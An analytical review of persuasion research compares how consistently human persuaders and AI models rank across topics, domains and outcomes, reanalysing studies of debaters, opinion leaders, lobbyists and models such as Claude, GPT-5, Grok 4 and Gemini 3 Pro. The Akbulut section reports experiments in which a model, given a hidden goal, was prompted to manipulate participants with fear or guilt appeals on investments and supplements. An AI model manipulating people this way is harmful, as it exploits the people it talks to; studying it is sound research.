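1. They asked 66 people to rate the personality of an imaginary persuasive person and an imaginary unpersuasive one. The ratings differed in the way they expected. This captures what people believe about persuaders, which is closer to reputation than to persuasion.
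2. They had 95 people take part in sets of two-person debates. Extraverts and people open to new experience were more persuasive, and people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) were less so.
3. They repeated this with 148 people but varied involvement, which means how much the matter under discussion concerns the people discussing it. The earlier pattern mostly returned, but only when involvement was low.

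The third result matters most because involvement differs from topic to topic. A plan to close a railway line matters far more to the people who commute on it than to anyone else. An outgoing persuader might therefore have a clear advantage over other persuaders on a subject the persuadee doesn't care about, but little or no advantage on one that affects the persuadee's life. That would be a persuader-by-topic interaction even if the persuaders' ranking stayed the same.

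It would also mean that researchers who test persuaders on dull topics overestimate how much personality matters on important ones. But Oreg and Sverdlik manipulated involvement rather than sampling topics, so their result suggests why some persuaders' advantage over others might vary by topic but does not show how much it varies.

People also differ in persuasive self-efficacy, their confidence that they can persuade others. It tends to be higher among extraverts and people with high self-esteem. It also depends on the setting, so the same person may feel confident with friends but not in a formal task or with a difficult audience. This evidence is self-reported and concerns settings rather than subjects. A questionnaire can't establish whether confident people are right about their ability, and in the study by Naunov and colleagues, the senders who emphasised how much they knew did worst.

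### Debate records

Websites where people argue in public keep records of thousands of persuaders over many years. In *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, Luu, Tan and Smith (2019) used records from Debate.org, where two people debate in writing and other users vote on who did better. Most voters sided with whoever they already agreed with, so Luu and colleagues counted only votes from people who had disagreed with a debater beforehand but still rated that debater's arguments as more convincing. They declared the debater with more of these votes the winner.

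They started from Elo ratings, which chess players use. Each debater has a single number, and the gap between two debaters' numbers gives the chance that A beats B:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A debater rated 1900 has a predicted 36% chance of beating one rated 2000. After each debate, the winner gains 32 × (1 − the winner's predicted chance) points and the loser loses the same number. In this example, the winner gains about 20 points if they are the lower-rated debater and about 12 if they are the higher-rated one.

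Luu and colleagues then tried to forecast the winner of a debate before it began, using the two debaters' ratings and their writing in earlier debates. The data set contained 4,486 debates among 1,284 users who had each completed at least five. Ratings and past writing together predicted the winner better than ratings alone, and almost as well as a method that used the text of the debate itself. Removing the ratings reduced accuracy by 5.8%, more than removing any other feature. Debaters also improved with practice, and their recent debates were more useful for forecasting than their early ones.

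People's records predict their later results, which is some evidence for a lasting trait. Luu and colleagues also checked the forecasts separately for politics, religion, philosophy and everything else, and found that their method beat the simpler ones in each category. This doesn't show that skill carries over between subjects, because each rating pools all of a user's past debates, whatever their subject. If someone debates only religion, their rating comes from religious debates and is used to forecast more religious debates. The method could therefore work well in every category even if nobody's skill carried over to another one.

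A better test would compute a debater's rating from debates about politics alone and use it to predict how that person does in debates about religion. The data would suit this test quite well because they cover 23 topic categories, according to *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (Li, Durmus and Cardie, 2020). But a debate has only about eight votes on average, so a researcher would need many debaters with long records in two categories.

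A win on Debate.org is also an imperfect measure of persuasion, because a voter can find an argument more convincing than its rival and still not change their mind, and there is no control group. A good record may also partly reflect a debater's standing in the community. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, predicted success best when they combined the language of a debate with information about the debaters' social interactions on the site. This standing would probably carry over from religion to politics, because many of the same people vote on both. A debater's rank could then be stable across subjects because the debater is well known.

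ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, provides a more direct measure. Users post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media* (Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2022) defined a person's persuasiveness as the share of their direct replies to original posts that earned a delta. It included only people who had written at least ten such replies. Of these 13,254 people, 80% had never earned a delta.

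That figure exaggerates how much people differ. Someone who changes a mind with 3% of their comments has a 74% chance of changing no minds with ten comments (0.97^10). Many of the people Wiegmann and colleagues classify as poor persuaders may therefore be no worse than those they classify as average, who succeed with up to 5% of their comments.

People on this forum also choose which opinions to challenge, which makes even a long record hard to interpret. Wiegmann and colleagues found that average persuaders almost doubled their success rate over their time on the forum, while good ones stayed about the same. An earlier analysis, *Winning Arguments* (2016), split the record of everyone with at least 16 attempts into four periods and found no improvement. One explanation it offers is that experienced challengers come to prefer opinions that are harder to change. Their skill would then be rising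 even though their success rate stayed flat.

### Opinion leaders

The oldest dispute about whether influence carries over between subjects is about opinion leaders, the people whom friends and neighbours go to for advice. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton called leaders monomorphic if they had influence in one narrow area and polymorphic if they had it in several. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld then studied the question in Decatur, Illinois. According to Kollár's *Decatur*, they studied 718 women over 16 and looked at influence in marketing, fashion, public affairs and cinema-going.

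In *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz and Lazarsfeld concluded that a woman who led in one of the first three fields was no more likely than chance would predict to lead in another. Reviewers of research on mass communication repeated this conclusion for years. In *Yes: There Are Generalized Opinion Leaders* (1964), Alan Marcus and Raymond Bauer corrected a conceptual error in the calculation of how much overlap chance would produce, which reversed the conclusion.

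Montgomery and Silk (1969), in *Patterns of Overlap in Opinion Leadership and Interest for Selected Categories*, work through the corrected calculation with answers from 931 American housewives. The women had said, for each of seven subjects, whether other people were more likely, less likely or about as likely to ask them for advice as most women they knew. Anyone who chose "more" counted as a leader. For household work and preparing food, the steps are:

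1. Find the share of leaders in each field. It was 12.352% for household work and 19.334% for preparing food.
2. Multiply the shares. If leadership in one field had nothing to do with leadership in the other, 0.12352 × 0.19334 = 2.388% of the women, or about 22, would lead in both by chance.
3. Count the women who actually led in both. There were 78, or 8.378%.

The observed overlap is three and a half times what chance would produce. In other words, about 68% of the leaders in household work also led in preparing food, compared with 19% of all the women. (Elsewhere Montgomery and Silk give the share of food leaders as 22.8%. This would raise the chance figure to 2.8%, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

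The answer depends heavily on whom the researcher counts in step 3. Of the 78 women who led in both household work and food, 72 also led in at least one other field. The remaining six are 0.6% of the sample. A researcher who compared that figure with the 2.4% expected by chance would conclude that leaders in one field are unusually unlikely to lead in the other, because the comparison leaves out the women with the widest influence.

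Montgomery and Silk repeated the calculation for all 120 combinations of two or more subjects. The overlap was larger than chance in 118 of them, and significantly so in 108. The exceptions all involved cars, where only 2.6% of the women were leaders. Even so, only one woman led in all seven subjects. About 59% led in none, 17% in one, 11% in two and 13% in three or more.

Other researchers got mixed results. Montgomery and Silk review four studies: one by Silk, two by Thomas Robertson and James Myers, and one by Charles King and John Summers. King and Summers's published article (1970) also reports substantial overlap.

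| Study | Who identified the leaders | People | Subjects | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silk | The people themselves | 177 | 5 dental products and services | None clear |
| Robertson and Myers | Other members of their group | 95 | Appliances, clothing, food | No significant correlation |
| Myers and Robertson | The people themselves | 246 | 10 kinds of purchase | Correlations of 0.05 to 0.49, with 40 of 45 significant |
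| King and Summers | The people themselves | 976 | 6 product categories | Correlations of 0.19 to 0.66, all significant |
| Montgomery and Silk | The people themselves | 931 | 7 kinds of purchase | Above chance in 118 of 120 combinations |

The only study in which other people identified the leaders found no significant overlap. This is a reason to doubt the overlap found in self-reports, because a woman who thinks well of herself may tick "more" for every subject even if she influences nobody. Montgomery and Silk recognise this problem and call for research that combines several measures, though they note that an earlier study found no link between answers to their question and a general habit of agreeing with questionnaires.

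The peer ratings aren't decisive either. With 95 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so researchers could easily have missed moderate overlap. The questionnaires also have problems. In *The King and Summers opinion leadership scale*, Flynn, Goldsmith and Eastman (1994) tested the seven questions King and Summers had used and found that they measure two things instead of one.

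King and Summers noticed that the overlap in opinion leadership was largest between products that appeal to similar interests. Montgomery and Silk could check this because they had also asked the women how interested they were in each subject. The more closely interest in two subjects was associated, the more closely leadership was too, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across the 21 pairs of subjects. They found the same correspondence with 16 topics in *Clusters of Consumer Interests and Opinion Leaders' Spheres of Influence* (1971). The women answered both questions in the same format, so some of this match may come from their answering habits.

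If the match is real, these women had influence over related subjects because they cared about them, and presumably knew more about them. A woman whom friends consult about clothes is likely to be consulted about furniture too, but not about cars. A general talent for changing minds should have produced about as much overlap between clothes and cars as between clothes and furniture. Giving advice is also different from persuading, because people ask for advice when they haven't made up their minds, and they may not follow it.

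### Lobbyists

Lobbyists try to influence politicians for a living, and the United States requires them to register the issues they work on. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used these records to study whether lobbyists' main asset is their knowledge of an issue or their access to particular politicians. The records covered about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008.

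Bertrand and colleagues measured expertise by how concentrated a lobbyist's work was. They calculated the share of the lobbyist's work, in dollars, that went to each issue, then squared the shares and added them up. A lobbyist who works only on health care scores 1, one who divides the work equally between health and defence scores 0.5, and one who divides it equally among ten issues scores 0.1. The average score was 0.34.

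To measure access, they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. This measure misses many ties, since of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to the relative.

Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists tend to follow politicians they know from one subject to another. When a member of Congress moves from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, a lobbyist with ties to that member becomes more likely to work on defence in the next Congress. This suggests that lobbyists are not mainly subject experts, since experts would keep to their subject.

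A lobbyist who moves from health to defence may still be lobbying the same politician. The lobbyist may keep that politician's trust, or already know what the politician's voters want, but these advantages would help little with a politician they had never met. Experiments such as those of Hackenburg and colleagues pair strangers at random, so they can't detect such advantages. A long and varied career in lobbying is also poor evidence of a general ability to persuade, because it may reflect a few good relationships.

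Expertise also matters somewhat. Politicians were mostly connected to lobbyists from their own party, but among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, experts were more likely than the others to belong to the opposite party. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians want information from people who know a subject, even opponents.

Bertrand and colleagues also compared what clients pay for connections and for expertise. In their 2011 working paper, they describe the premium for connections as considerably larger. In the published article they conclude, more cautiously, that connections bring in extra money more consistently than expertise does. Pay measures what clients think a lobbyist is worth, so it is closer to reputation than to persuasion, and neither the payments nor the issue records show whether a lobbyist changed a politician's mind. But clients have money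 at stake, and they don't seem to think subject knowledge is essential. When an issue became prominent in Congress, specialists in it earned no more than before, and most of the extra work went to lobbyists who had not specialised in it.

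## AI models compared across policy issues

Chen and colleagues came closer than other researchers comparing AI models to the crossed design needed to test whether models keep the same ranking across issues. They ran two experiments on US policy, with 19,145 participants, seven models and two proposals. One proposal would raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the other would let undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge state residents.

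### Seven models on two issues

In the first experiment, run in August 2025, every model argued for the immigration proposal and against the higher minimum wage. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Model | For the immigration proposal | Against the higher minimum wage | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | 6.8 |
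| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 6.1 |

All four models did worse on the minimum wage, by almost the same amount. This resembles the invented case in which Anna stays ahead of Ben. The topic effect is nearly seven points, and there is hardly any persuader-by-topic interaction. Some of the similarity between the four drops must be luck, because sampling error alone should have given them a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

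Grok 4 ranks last on immigration, just below GPT-4.1, but passes it on the minimum wage by one point, which is well within the margin of error. Grok 4 ranks last on both issues when persuasiveness is measured by the original five-point answers instead of the number of people on the persuader's side.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested three newer models alongside Grok 4. This time each model argued against the participant's existing view, so the conversations covered both stances on both issues. Refusals can't explain the differences between models, because a model (Claude) declined to take a side in only one conversation. The next table pools the two stances on each issue, with standard errors in brackets.

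| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 (12.1) | 16.7 (1.4) |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 (6.7) | 14.5 (1.4) |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 (10.0) | 13.6 (1.4) |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 (7.1) | 10.7 (1.4) |

The models rank in the same order of persuasiveness on both issues, so Chen and colleagues conclude that persuasive ability "generalizes across issues rather than being issue-specific".

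If the four models were equally persuasive, they would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in the same order on both issues. The matching order is fair evidence that the models differ, but most of that evidence comes from the top and bottom of the table. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are less than a point apart on both issues, so a rerun could easily reverse them. Grok 4's last place is more secure because it came last in all four combinations of issue and stance. If the models were equally persuasive, the chance that some model would do that is 1 in 64.

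The bigger difficulty is that the comparison covers only two issues, both from US politics. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats GPT-5 on seven issues out of ten and loses on the other three. On two randomly chosen issues, it would win both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Testing two issues can show that a ranking isn't peculiar to one of them, but it gives little evidence of how often the ranking would fail on others.

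### Arguing for and arguing against

The standard errors for immigration are large because the pooling method treats any difference between the results for the two stances as uncertainty, and on immigration those results differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 31.4 points when it argued for the proposal and by 7.1 when it argued against it. Half of that gap is about 12.1, which is the standard error in the table. Every model had a large gap in the same direction, so the uncertainty is mostly about the size of the effects and much less about the models' order.

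The results for each stance raise a more serious doubt.

| Model | Immigration, for | Immigration, against | Minimum wage, for | Minimum wage, against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

Claude led GPT-5 by 8.9 points when arguing for the immigration proposal but trailed it by 2.0 points when arguing against it. This swing of 10.9 points is about three standard errors, but it is the largest in the table, and singling it out exaggerates how inconsistent the models are. Claude's average lead of 3.5 points on immigration describes neither stance well. Across both issues, Claude was well ahead of GPT-5 when arguing for a policy (26.2 points to 20.9), but the two were nearly equal when arguing against one (11.8 and 11.9).

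The reversal is clearer in the half of the conversations where both models had the same simple prompt, with no instructions on how to persuade. In these conversations, which model was more persuasive depended on what it had to argue. On the five-point answer scale, Claude beat GPT-5 by 0.21 points when arguing for the immigration proposal, but GPT-5 beat Claude by 0.25 points when arguing against it and by 0.22 points when arguing against the higher minimum wage. Each difference is at least twice its standard error.

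Stance alone might not explain this, because the models argued for the immigration proposal only with people who opposed it, and against it only with people who supported it. Claude may be especially good at making the case for immigration, or at talking to people who are against it. An experiment that assigned stances at random could distinguish between these explanations.

The ranking also depends on how researchers score the answers. Counting supporters misses anyone who moves from strong to mild support. When the full five-point scale is used for the minimum wage, GPT-5 leads with 0.63 points, followed by Gemini 3 with 0.58, and Claude drops to third with 0.57. These differences are small compared with their standard errors, and Claude's third place partly reflects how the pooling method weights the two stances. A simple average would put Claude second. Grok 4 is last under both scoring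 methods.

Which stance was easier to argue depended on the measure of persuasion. All four models did better arguing for a higher minimum wage than against it by number of supporters, but worse on the five-point scale.

### The same model with a different prompt

Participants in these experiments talked with a model combined with a prompt, the instructions that the researchers gave it. Half of the conversations used a plain prompt that asked the model to persuade, and the other half used an "information" prompt that asked it to rely on facts and evidence. The following effects from the second experiment pool both issues and both stances.

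| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment, on both issues, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one topic. The ranking of models therefore seems to depend more on the prompt than on whether the subject is immigration or the minimum wage. The published ranking, which puts Claude first, averages results from the two prompts.

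The information prompt came from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where it performed best of eight prompts. Its average effect across their models was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt. Chen and colleagues used the same wording and found no overall benefit. They suggest that GPT-5's result may be due to its unusually frequent calls to action under the plain prompt, such as urging people to ring their state representative. Conversations with more of these calls tended to move people further, but conversations with more sources and numbers did not. These are only correlations, and they may not reflect the effect of the calls themselves, since a model may be quicker to suggest ringing a politician when the other person is already being persuaded.

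Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on ten British issues give some independent support for ranking Claude first, since Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive of the models they tested. But all their attitude experiments used the information prompt, the same prompt with which Claude came first in the American study. The British result has yet to be checked with a plain prompt.

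### AI's lead over people

The gap between AI and human persuaders has been more consistent, at least in direction. In the first American experiment, AI models moved opinion on immigration by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Even Grok 4, the weakest model on that issue, beat the video by more than five points.

For the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues compared AI with a human advertisement from their earlier study. The advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points in that study, or 5.9 after they reweighted its viewers to resemble the new participants. AI averaged 13.6 points, so it led by 3.9 points without the reweighting and 7.7 with it. Both comparisons set a conversation against a video lasting less than a minute, so some of AI's lead may come from the format. A human who could answer questions might have done better than either video.

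The typed conversations in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues avoid this problem. In those conversations, AI led by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically significant on all ten issues.

A lead can triple like this without changing sign if some topics are easier for everyone. Suppose AI is always 1.8 times as persuasive as people. On a hard issue where people shift opinion by 4 points, AI shifts it by 7.2, a lead of 3.2 points. On an easy issue where people shift it by 12 points, AI shifts it by 21.6, a lead of 9.6 points. This tripling counts as interaction in the sense used earlier, even though AI's relative advantage is constant and no persuader has a special talent for either topic.

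People's prior attitudes can have a similar effect. Among people at the 25th percentile of initial support for the stance, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points. At the 75th percentile, it was 3.7. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who already agree have less room to move. AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). AI's lead would therefore tend to be smaller on an issue that most people already support or know well, even if AI and humans argued about it as well as they argue about other issues.

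Sampling error accounts for some of the range too. The first two experiments had roughly 650 AI conversations and 420 human ones per issue. If single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, each issue's lead has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even if the true lead were the same on all ten issues, the measured leads would typically span about four points. The observed range is 6.6 points, which suggests that the true lead varies across issues with a standard deviation of somewhat under two points.

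AI led by about six points on average, so that much variation would still leave it ahead on nearly every issue of the same kind. Coached elite debaters, the strongest human group, trailed AI by only 4.1 points on average, so they may have been about level with it on the issue where AI's overall lead was smallest.

### Topics on which people have strong opinions

An earlier experiment appears to show AI's lead fading on harder topics. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short online debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The design had three parts:

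1. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4.
2. In half of the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.
3. The proposition came from one of three groups of ten, which the researchers had formed by asking 60 US residents how strongly they felt about each one.

This gives twelve conditions with 50 debates each. Participants argued a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

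Salvi and colleagues estimated the odds that a participant ended up above a given level of agreement with the opponent's side. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. GPT-4 with personal details raised these odds by 81% compared with an ordinary human opponent (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without personal details, it raised them by 22%, which was not statistically significant.

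GPT-4 with personal details was clearly more persuasive than humans on propositions about which people had weak or moderate opinions. On propositions about which people had strong opinions, its advantage was 64%, with an interval from −15% to 216%. GPT-4 without personal details wasn't clearly more persuasive than humans in any of the three groups.

This is weak evidence that strong opinions remove AI's advantage. An estimate of 64% is not much lower than 81%, and the interval includes both no advantage and one twice as large as the average. If the true advantage on these topics were 81%, a comparison this imprecise would fail to detect it more than half the time. The experiment also had only five debates per proposition in each condition, far too few to compare individual propositions.

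The importance of personal details has also become less certain. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error in the direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without these details. The difference had appeared statistically significant (P = 0.04), but the corrected value is 0.07. GPT-4 with personal details, which was clearly ahead on some topics, may therefore not be much more persuasive than GPT-4 without them, which was clearly ahead on none.

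GPT-4's results may also have been modest because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models that had to write at human length and speed were no more persuasive than coached debaters. So the contrast between the two studies may have more to do with how much the AI could write than with the topics it argued about.

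### Nineteen models and 707 stances

Hackenburg and colleagues covered the broadest range of topics in 2025. Their three experiments, with 76,977 participants in total, tested 19 models on 707 British policy stances. Each participant discussed a randomly assigned issue. In the first experiment, 13 models argued for ten selected stances. The second and third used a separate set of 697 stances, covering areas from housing to foreign policy.

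Three models argued for stances from both sets, so their average effects can be compared:

| Model | Ten stances | 697 stances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.4 | 8.5 and 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.2 | 5.9 |

No model's average changed by more than about 0.7 points. The small Llama model stayed well behind the other two, which were roughly level on both sets. This suggests that ten well-chosen topics may be able to stand in for several hundred. But two sets of topics can have the same average even if the effects within each set vary widely. A model that moves people by 2 points on half of its topics and by 15 on the other half has the same average as one that moves them by 8.5 points on every topic.

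Hackenburg and colleagues don't report how widely the effects vary across the issues. The 170 tables in their supplement break the results down by model, prompt, training method and use of personal information, but none gives effects by issue or ranks the models on each issue. The largest study of AI persuasion across topics therefore provides good averages but no direct evidence on whether the models rank the same from one issue to the next.

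The experiments collected the kind of data that another team could use to estimate the topic effects and the persuader-by-topic interaction separately. The second and third experiments had 47,417 participants across 697 stances, or about 68 per stance, divided among several models and a control group. That is too few to measure the effect on any one stance with useful precision. But a mixed model fitted to all 697 noisy results could still estimate these quantities, because the noise averages out over the whole set.

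The models' averages rank them reliably across the full set of stances. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first with 11.8 points, followed by GPT-4.5 with 10.5, Grok-3 with 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 8.6. If each model were more persuasive on some stances than others, with a standard deviation of 3 points, this would shift its average over 697 stances by only about 0.1 points. The largest gap is between the two versions of GPT-4o, so a model's name alone doesn't indicate how persuasive it is.

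The ranking would be much less reliable for a single topic. The four models' averages have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so with the same 3-point interaction, the expected correlation between their true effects on two random stances would be only about 0.2. For the 13 models in the first experiment, it would be about 0.4, only because their averages are further apart, ranging from 1.2 points for a tiny model to above 8 for several others.

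## AI models across domains and outcomes

The model rankings in the previous section come from conversations about public policy, and the scores measure opinions. A company or a campaign may also want an AI model to sell a product, influence what people do with their savings or collect donations. There are fewer experiments on these tasks, and their results are harder to compare.

### Policy, investments and supplements

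Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each domain had between 3,189 and 3,603 participants, 10,101 in all. Every experiment had the same steps:

1. The participant gives a starting opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns the participant at random to one of three groups. Two groups chat with the AI for at least five exchanges, and the control group reads flip cards. Both the AI and the cards favour one side.
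3. The participant gives a final opinion.
4. The participant gets two chances to act on it, one free and one that costs money.

The two AI groups were given different prompts. The manipulative prompt told the model to use cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. The goal-only prompt gave the model the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

The steps were the same in every domain, but what participants had to decide was not.

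| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Support or oppose a policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments | Split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Choose between a stronger supplement with more drawbacks and a gentler one |
| Topic | One of three, assigned at random | One pair of funds | Sleep, digestion or inflammation, as the participant prefers |
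| Flip cards | Opinions supposedly taken from search results | Views of financial analysts | Reviews from a focus group |
| Free action | Sign a petition | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Ask to consult a health adviser |
| Paid action | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group | Stake a bonus on the chosen split | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers invented the funds, supplements, reviews and campaign groups.

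The threshold for counting a participant as persuaded depended on where they started. People who began on the opposite side from the AI had to cross the midpoint of the scale. People who began on the AI's side, or exactly in the middle, had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the AI's end of the scale. For example, if the AI argued for a policy, someone who started at 60 out of 100 had to reach at least 80.

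The next table gives the odds of each outcome with the AI divided by the odds with the cards. The brackets show 95% intervals. A value of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Domain | AI, goal-only prompt | AI, manipulative prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger belief | Public policy | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| | Finance | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
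| | Health | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Changed sides | Public policy | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| | Finance | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| | Health | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Free action | Public policy | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| | Finance | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| | Health | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Paid action | Public policy | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
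| | Finance | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| | Health | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Health ranks last on every outcome, whichever prompt the AI had. With the goal-only prompt, the AI was worse than the cards at strengthening people's beliefs about supplements. Finance ranks first by a wide margin for both kinds of belief change.

The domains differ much less for actions. Policy ranks first on the free action and finance on the paid one. With the manipulative prompt, finance and health differ on the paid action by only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

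### What the flip cards did

Part of the difference between domains comes from the cards. Akbulut and colleagues publish counts from which readers can calculate how often people's beliefs changed in each group.

| Outcome | Domain | Flip cards | AI, goal-only prompt | AI, manipulative prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger belief | Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
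| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Changed sides | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

With the manipulative prompt, the AI strengthened beliefs most often in health and least often in finance, the reverse of the order by odds ratio. The odds ratio for finance is high (4.76) mainly because the cards strengthened few people's beliefs there. They succeeded with 99 people and failed with 489 (odds of 0.20), while the AI succeeded with 316 and failed with 328 (odds of 0.96).

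The AI also got more people to change sides in finance than in the other domains, whichever prompt it had, so weak cards don't explain everything.

These percentages aren't persuasive effects either. Without a neutral control group, there is no telling how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strong health cards may partly explain the AI's poor result in health. They suggest that focus-group reviews may have appealed to people more than analysts' views. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the cards. On a five-point scale, participants rated the AI's knowledge at 2.8 (goal-only) and 3.3 (manipulative) in health, compared with more than 4 in the other two domains, and they found it more repetitive in health. The AI's conversations about health therefore seem to have been worse, perhaps because of its safety training.

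The actions are hard to compare too. In finance, the stake could double, stay the same or halve, which many people would consider a good bet, and 52% of the card group took it. In policy, the money was a donation, and only 12% of the card group gave any. A petition counted only if it supported the side the AI or the cards had argued for. The definitions for finance and health refer only to the participant's own chosen split or supplement, so they may also count people who rejected the AI's advice and acted on their own judgement.

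### Whether one domain predicts another

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that "none of these domains is highly predictive of the others". Google DeepMind (2026) put this more strongly in its announcement of the research: "success in one domain does not predict success in another".

This is reasonable as a claim about level stability. Someone who knew only that Gemini 3 Pro had easily beaten the finance cards would have guessed wrong about health. The experiments support the researchers' recommendation to test a model in the domains where people will use it.

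The researchers tested only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, so their results can't support a claim about whether models rank in the same order across domains. If every AI model did better in finance than in health, but the models ranked in the same order in both, success in finance would predict very well which model does best in health. Testing Gemini 3 Pro alone would still produce exactly the results in the tables.

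The only hint about whether persuaders rank in the same order across domains and outcomes comes from comparing the two prompts. The manipulative prompt did at least as well as the goal-only prompt on all four outcomes in all three domains, which suggests a stable order. However, only three of these twelve differences were statistically significant, and the twelve aren't independent because the same people appear in several of them. The comparison is also between prompts, not models.

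Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on every outcome in every domain, mostly between India and the other two. These tests have a similar limit, because they pool the AI groups with the card group. They show that people in some countries change their minds or sign petitions more often, regardless of what is persuading them, but not that the AI's advantage over the cards differs by country.

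### A meta-analysis with the opposite order

Other evidence seems to contradict the finding that AI is weakest in health. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI persuaders with human ones. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave twelve results, of which six were on politics, four on health and two on other subjects.

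They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The overall average was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so they found no general difference between AI and people. But the results varied widely, and sampling error accounts for only about a quarter of that variation.

Hölbling and colleagues compared domains directly and found that AI's advantage over people was almost the same in politics and health (a difference of 0.04, p = 0.64). They found a statistically significant difference only when they adjusted for the AI model and the format together, with AI's advantage 0.22 larger in health than in politics (p = 0.008).

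That adjusted figure is fragile. The statistical model estimates six quantities from twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise. The statistical model also implies that GPT-3-generation AI models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

All four health results came from single messages, while four of the six political results came from conversations. The only health and political results that match in both format and model generation are four from single messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two from a study of pro-vaccination messages and two from a study of policy messages. The adjusted difference between health and politics depends almost entirely on comparing these two studies, which measured different outcomes. Participants in the vaccination study said how effective they thought the messages were, while those in the policy study said whether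 they supported the policy.

Even if AI's advantage over people really is larger in health, this is compatible with the DeepMind result, because the two comparisons have different opponents. In an invented example, all the effects are in points, measured against a neutral chat:

| | Public policy | Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI model | 10 | 8 |
| Flip cards | 4 | 7 |
| Human writers | 9 | 3 |

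The AI leads the cards by six points on policy and by one on health. It leads the human writers by one point on policy and by five on health. A team that compared the AI only with the cards would report that it is weak on health, and a team that compared it only with the human writers would report that it is strong, though the AI's own effect is nearly the same in both domains.

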